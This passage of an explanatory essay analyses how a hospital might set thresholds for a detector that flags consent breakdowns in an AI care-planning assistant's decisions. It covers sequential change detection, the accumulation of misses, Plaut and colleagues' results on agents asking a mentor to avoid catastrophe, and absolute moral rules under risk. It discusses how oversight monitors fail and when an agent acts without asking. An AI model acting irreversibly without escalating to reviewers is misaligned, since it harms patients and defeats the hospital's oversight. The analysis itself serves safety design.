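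An ordinary case lowers the total by 4.5 on average, so it rarely gets far from zero, while a breakdown raises it by 4.5 on average. Scores of 2, 2.5 and 2 in a row would add 1.5, 3 and 1.5, for a total of 6. None of these scores would exceed a threshold of 3, but together they provide as much evidence as a single score of 3.5.

Making false alarms rarer delays detection. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) plots CUSUM's average delay against the logarithm of its false-alarm rate. When false alarms are already rare, each additional case of average delay makes them about 90 times rarer at d' = 3, but only about 1.6 times rarer at d' = 1.

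Pooling scores also helps much less when they aren't independent. If four scores from one patient have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging them raises the separation from 3 to only about 3.8. If the man answers four times with his implant running, all four answers may reflect the same altered wishes, and asking him again would not reveal this.

If the first missed breakdown does irreparable harm, evidence from later cases comes too late. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) studies detectors that must raise the alarm within a set number of cases after a change. When the alarm must come on the very first case, the best rule for a given average time between false alarms uses only the current score. This rule, called a Shewhart test, is the same as the single threshold the care-planning assistant already has. Earlier cases don't help because they came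 before the change. If the detector has two or more cases in which to raise the alarm, the best rule combines recent scores.

(The theory assumes that the detector's designers know both score distributions and that cases are independent. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) adds that the Shewhart test performs extremely well for large changes even by the usual standard of average delay, while small ones require CUSUM.)

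The hospital can still pool evidence if it does so before acting. If a decision can wait a week, the assistant could leave the patient's care unchanged, ask him on several days with the implant on and off, and act only once it has all the answers. If the decision has to be made tonight, the hospital has only one score from the detector.

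## Whether any threshold works when one miss is unacceptable

Whatever threshold the hospital chooses, the care-planning assistant will sometimes act on a breakdown that scored too low to raise a flag. Someone who thinks that even one such miss is unacceptable may conclude that the hospital shouldn't be choosing a threshold at all. The argument is:

1. No missed breakdown is acceptable.
2. The scores of breakdowns and ordinary cases overlap, so every threshold leaves some chance of a miss unless the detector flags everything.
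3. A detector that flags everything is useless.
4. Therefore, no threshold works.

The overlap is hard to deny for consent, because even a very low score doesn't rule out a breakdown. But "no missed breakdown is acceptable" could mean either that every miss is terrible when it happens, which most people would accept about a serious violation of consent, or that even the smallest chance of a miss is intolerable. The argument depends on the second, stronger claim, which rules out far more than detectors.

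### How misses accumulate

The argument is right that even a low miss rate per breakdown can make at least one miss likely over many breakdowns. If the detector misses each breakdown with probability m, and the misses are independent, its chance of catching all n breakdowns is (1 − m)^n. The care-planning assistant encounters about 100 breakdowns in ten years. At a 1% miss rate, the chance of catching them all is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the detector will probably miss at least one.

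To keep the chance of any miss in ten years below 1%, the miss rate has to be about 0.01%. With d' = 3, this puts the threshold at −0.72, where the detector flags 76% of ordinary cases.

| Miss rate | Ordinary cases flagged | Chance of no miss in 10 breakdowns | In 100 breakdowns | In 1,000 breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 76% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
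| 1 in a million | 96% | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Ten hospitals using the assistant for ten years would see about 1,000 breakdowns in total. A developer promising a 99% chance of no miss across all ten would therefore need a stricter threshold than a single hospital making the same promise for itself.

Misses may not be independent. In the extreme case, the detector might have a 99% chance of catching all 100 breakdowns and a 1% chance of missing every one, perhaps because they all involve the same new treatment. The average number of misses is the same as before, but the chance of a decade without a miss rises from 37% to 99%. A hospital that looked only at the chance of any miss would prefer this detector, even though a failure would mean missing all 100 breakdowns.

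Hidden breakdowns, which score exactly like ordinary cases, make it much harder to catch every breakdown. If 5% of breakdowns are hidden, a threshold of −0.72 gives only a 30% chance of catching all 100. Raising that chance back to 99% would require flagging 99.8% of decisions.

### Flagging everything is not enough

Reviewing all 1,000,000 decisions would take 83 full-time reviewers, and they would still miss some breakdowns. If they recognize 95% of the breakdowns they see, their chance of catching all 100 in ten years is 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

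A hospital that switched the assistant off would have the same problem, because its staff would then make the million decisions and sometimes misjudge consent themselves. A standard that tolerates no chance of a miss rules out every way of providing care, so the hospital can't use it to choose between a detector, a team of reviewers and an ordinary ward.

A more useful standard compares the assistant with the best alternative. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this comparison mathematically. At each of T steps, an agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows it what he would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying these probabilities gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps.

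The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own chance. Plaut and colleagues look for an agent whose regret approaches zero as T grows, while the share of steps at which it asks for help also approaches zero. Ordinary learning theory usually requires only that the *average* loss per step approaches zero, which would permit any number of catastrophes as long as they became rare. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, so it can learn only by asking.

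### Why asking less and less can be fatal

Without further assumptions, no agent can ask for help ever more rarely and still guarantee that it avoids catastrophe about as reliably as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the time horizon T grows. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

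Suppose that situations are points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and that the agent always has two actions. The line has 2,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss decides which action is perfectly safe in each one. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but becomes more dangerous towards the middle, where it has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The average chance across the section is 1 in 8,000.

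An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps can learn the safe action in at most half of the sections. It has to guess in the others because the coin tosses make the sections independent, so it will take the wrong action about 250,000 times. Each error is nearly harmless, but the agent's chance of surviving all of them is less than 1 in a trillion.

The proof requires more sections than questions, so that the agent has to guess in many of them, but far fewer sections than steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would be so safe that even an agent that erred at every step would have at least a 61% chance of survival. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, some number of sections always meets both conditions.

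An agent that keeps asking questions at a fixed rate does much better. If it asked 100,000 questions in the same million steps, with 200,000 sections to make its task hard, it would have about a 73% chance of survival.

The coin tosses make this an extreme case, because two patients who differ slightly in age wouldn't need opposite verdicts on consent for no reason. But the result shows that an agent allowed to ask for help still isn't safe unless it can use the answer to one question to learn about other situations.

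### When asking less can be safe

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by adding two assumptions. One is *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation. If two situations are a distance r apart, replacing the mentor's action in one with the mentor's action from the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × r, for some constant L. The example with 2,000 sections satisfies this assumption, so the assumption isn't sufficient by itself.

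The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In the coin-toss example, as the number of sections grows, the class of possible policies comes to include every pattern of safe actions, so seeing part of the pattern reveals nothing about the rest. Plaut and colleagues exclude such classes by requiring a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns a class can fit. (If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region.)

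At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight, based on how well the policy has matched the mentor's answers, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. It finds the action that this policy recommends.
3. It looks for a similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If it finds none within a set distance, it asks the mentor.
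4. It also asks at random some of the time, so that it can keep correcting the weights.

The distance check is a breakdown detector with a threshold, and it limits how dangerous each of the agent's mistakes can be. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes. Plaut and colleagues choose the threshold to suit the number of steps, so that the total added risk approaches zero.

The bound on regret approaches zero very slowly when situations have many features. With n features and T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the bound shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10 features and a million steps give about 720,000 questions and a regret bound of about 0.52. A guarantee that the agent is at most 52 percentage points more likely than its mentor to cause a catastrophe would be of little use, and the omitted logarithm alone would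 raise the bound above 1. A patient's record has far more than 10 relevant features, so the bound would shrink even more slowly.

The local generalization assumption also conflicts with the idea that any single miss is a catastrophe, because it implies that every mistake in a familiar-looking situation is only slightly dangerous. Plaut and colleagues prove that without this assumption the agent can again be almost certain to fail, even when the class of policies is very simple. In their proof, the safe action is the same everywhere except in one small section, where one wrong action is fatal. An agent that asks too few questions will probably never find that section by asking.

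The man with the brain implant could be in such a section. Whether local generalization holds for him depends on how the hospital measures similarity. The assistant asks for help if the measure gives the implant enough weight to place him far from the other patients, and otherwise it acts.

### When the agent's actions shape what comes next

In the model above, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations. But a care decision often changes what happens next, since a patient who has had an operation can't go back to being someone who hasn't. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where an action can permanently change which situations the agent can reach later.

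The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which. No strategy can reliably avoid the bad action, and trying an action to find out could be disastrous. Researchers have avoided the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, by giving the agent prior knowledge of what is safe, or by allowing it to ask for help. Some have also measured success only by how well the agent does from its current position. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs as well as possible, because no action available there would earn more reward.

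The 2025 paper instead compares the agent's whole history with the one the mentor would have had from the same starting point. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, it proves that the average reward shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help approach zero. It also improves the earlier bound on the number of questions. The table compares the two results for a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures for added risk show how the bounds scale and are not predictions.

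| Features | Questions (2024) | Added risk (2024) | Questions (2025) | Added risk (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With 10 features, the newer bound on questions falls to 10% of steps only after about 10^22 steps. The care-planning assistant would take 10^16 years to make that many decisions.

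In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when there are many features, these bounds are barely better than asking the mentor at every step. They suggest that starting the agent with a set of existing records could improve the bounds considerably. They also acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and that the algorithm needs to measure the distance between situations perfectly. This is like requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem of overlapping scores, because it assumes scores that don't overlap.

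Both guarantees also depend on how safe the mentor is. The earlier paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. This dependence on a mentor is a serious limitation for consent, because specialists disagree about some of the cases where the assistant most needs help.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Someone might reply that violating consent is so wrong that no saving in reviewers' time could justify any added risk of it. Philosophers say that one consideration has *lexical priority* over another if no amount of the second can outweigh it. For instance, many people think that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches.

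Treating a missed breakdown as unacceptable by assigning it an infinite loss makes most decisions impossible to compare. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a disease that is fatal if untreated. All three cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously choose the last one. But if a death counts as an infinite loss, all three drugs have an infinite expected loss, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite.

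If missing a breakdown in the hospital counts as an infinite loss, flagging everything would be the best policy with reviewers who catch every breakdown they are shown. But if reviewers can miss breakdowns too, then flagging everything, flagging nothing and every threshold in between have the same infinite expected loss.

The hospital could avoid infinity by making the chance of a miss as low as possible and considering reviewers' time only to break ties. This ranks the three drugs correctly. However, the hospital would have to pursue even a tiny reduction in risk, no matter how much of the reviewers' time it took. After reviewing every decision once, it would have to review them all a second time, then a third, as long as another review had any chance of finding something.

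Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that any absolute rule runs into this kind of problem under uncertainty. His example is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. If the rule forbids any chance of punishing someone innocent, courts can never punish anyone. If it applies only when the defendant is certainly innocent, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.

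The remaining option is to forbid punishment only when the chance of innocence exceeds some limit. Huemer objects that such a limit can permit each of two acts, whether or not the other is done, but forbid doing both because their combined risk is too high. He thinks this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Huemer says a similar argument appears in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006). Its main example is a skier who endangers several people's lives. Someone could save them by killing the skier, but doesn't know whether the threat is intentional.

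Small risks add up over many decisions. At a threshold of 0.674, every decision the care-planning assistant makes without review has less than a 1 in a million chance of being a breakdown, so a rule that allowed risks of up to 1 in a million per decision would permit them all. But the assistant makes about 750,000 such decisions a year, and together they have about a 10% chance of including a missed breakdown. Huemer makes the same point about a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted limit. After millions of trials, the court will almost certainly have punished an innocent person.

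Applying the limit to total risk leads to other odd results. In Huemer's example, a jury might need stronger evidence because other juries had used up most of the permitted risk. If each person counted only their own past decisions, jurors in the same trial could need different standards of proof. Similarly, the hospital might have to treat a patient more cautiously in December than an identical patient in January.

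Another possibility is to limit the risk to each individual. Huemer objects with the example of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one person, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each containing a million civilians. If the limit is 10% per person, the soldier may destroy a city, because each civilian's risk is only 10%, but may not shoot the one person. A limit on each patient's risk may still be a sensible protection, but the hospital also has to consider how many patients it harms.

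Some absolute rules forbid intentional harm but allow harm that is only a foreseen side effect. This distinction doesn't help here, even if the hospital never intends to violate consent. Huemer points out that we can still ask how likely it must be that someone is innocent before intentionally harming him is wrong. Similarly, the hospital intends to treat the man with the implant but doesn't know whether he consents.

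### Naming a tolerable risk

Defenders of absolute rules have replied that some risks are small enough to ignore. Smith credits Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) with pioneering the use of these *de minimis* risks to defend lexical priority. In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that critics have confused different kinds of non-consequentialist theory, and proves which combinations of commitments are possible.

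Huemer's objections may not defeat every absolute rule. But a hospital that keeps such a rule has to specify which risks it will ignore, both in a single decision and added up over many, and doing so sets a tolerable chance of a miss.

Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. That might avoid naming a probability, but someone would still have to decide how abnormal an outcome must be for its risk to be negligible. The proposal also seems a poor fit for a detector with overlapping scores. The overlap means that some breakdowns will score low, so a low-scoring breakdown is rare but not abnormal.

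Huemer prefers to give even very serious wrongs a finite weight, which can be large enough that only extreme circumstances would outweigh it. If a wrong has weight W when it is certain, a probability p of committing it has weight p × W. The cost rule uses the same reasoning.

People who find such a trade-off offensive can instead set a limit, such as "at most a 1% chance of any missed breakdown in ten years." This limit implies a miss rate of about 0.01%, which determines the threshold if the hospital knows the base rate and the breakdown curve. Because the limit covers all patients over a stated period, the hospital can't meet it by dividing the same risk into smaller pieces. Some chance of a catastrophe remains, as it does in every ward without an assistant.

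### When stopping also does harm

So far, a false alarm has only taken up reviewers' time. If it also delays care, flagging everything may not be the most cautious policy, because a patient waiting for a review may go without pain relief or miss a dose of an urgent medicine. In Smith's example, the doctor can't avoid risk by refusing to choose a drug, because the untreated disease would kill the patient.

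The man with the implant may have no safe default either. If the assistant leaves the device on, it may override what he wants when the device is off. If it switches the device off until someone can review the case, it overrides his lucid request to keep the device on, and his symptoms may return.

A hospital can set a threshold in such cases without putting a price on reviewers' time. Suppose that a flag occasionally delays care so badly that the harm is as grave as a missed breakdown, and that the hospital wants to minimize the total number of these grave harms. With d' = 3 and reviews that correct every flagged breakdown, the results would be:

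| Chance that a flag causes grave harm | Best threshold | Missed breakdowns a year | Grave harms from false flags a year | Total | Total if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | −0.035 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.3 | 10 |

If one flag in 100,000 causes grave harm, flagging everything causes about 10 grave harms a year, the same as flagging nothing. Even someone who thinks no amount of saved time could justify a grave harm should then prefer a threshold of 1.5 to either extreme.

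This reasoning assumes that both kinds of harm count equally. Someone who thinks treating a patient without consent is much worse than leaving him untreated would choose a lower threshold. But if they think consent has absolute priority, they must accept any number of deaths from delayed treatment to prevent one violation of consent. Few people who call a missed breakdown unacceptable are likely to mean that.

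### Changing the problem

The hospital can often do more by changing what the assistant is allowed to do than by moving the threshold. The most promising change is to make its actions reversible wherever possible. For example, the assistant might adjust the implant for one day instead of permanently, then ask the man again with the device off. A missed breakdown would still wrong him for a day, but staff could prevent most of the lasting harm.

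Suppose that only 20,000 of the million yearly decisions are irreversible, and that they include 5 of the 10 breakdowns. Staff could review all 20,000. Having two people check each decision separately would take between three and four full-time reviewers, compared with 83 to review all million decisions once. If each reviewer recognizes 95% of breakdowns, their errors are independent, and either can stop a decision, they would miss an irreversible breakdown about once every 80 years. Flagging every decision is therefore a good policy when the group is small enough. The detector can handle the other 980,000 decisions, where a miss is less serious and the hospital can use a higher threshold.

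This works only if the hospital correctly identifies which decisions are irreversible. Several small reversible changes can add up to an irreversible one. Staff also have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it, and the man may seem content while his implant is running. The assistant should therefore schedule the second conversation before it makes the change, without waiting for a complaint.

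Having the assistant make fewer autonomous decisions also reduces the number of misses, but if the hospital cut decisions at random, it would have to cut 99% of them. At a 1% miss rate, the chance of any miss in ten years would stay at or below about 1% only if there were no more than one breakdown in that time. That would limit the assistant to 10,000 decisions a year instead of a million. Staff would make the other 990,000, and patients would be safer only if staff made fewer serious mistakes about consent than the assistant and its detector.

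Targeted cuts avoid far more breakdowns for each decision removed. If the brain-stimulation clinic accounts for 3,000 decisions a year and 1 in 1,000 of them is a breakdown, keeping the assistant out of the clinic would remove 0.3% of its decisions and 30% of its breakdowns. This helps only with kinds of breakdown that the hospital already knows about. It also leaves the clinic's hardest cases with staff, who may have no good answer either. Before an operation, staff could at least ask patients to write down what they would want if the implant changed their wishes, so that whoever decides later has some record of their earlier views.

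With better separation between the scores, a strict limit would require fewer reviews. At a miss rate of 0.01%, the detector would flag 764,000 ordinary decisions a year with a d' of 3, 389,000 with a d' of 4, 100,000 with a d' of 5 and 11,000 with a d' of 6. Asking patients more questions, or recording their wishes over several weeks, might provide some of the missing evidence.

But a hospital would struggle to show that any detector was this good. It would need about 30,000 held-out breakdowns to establish a miss rate of 0.01% with 95% confidence. At 10 breakdowns a year, collecting them would take 3,000 years. At a d' of 6, if 1 breakdown in 10,000 looked exactly like an ordinary case, the true miss rate would be twice the predicted rate.
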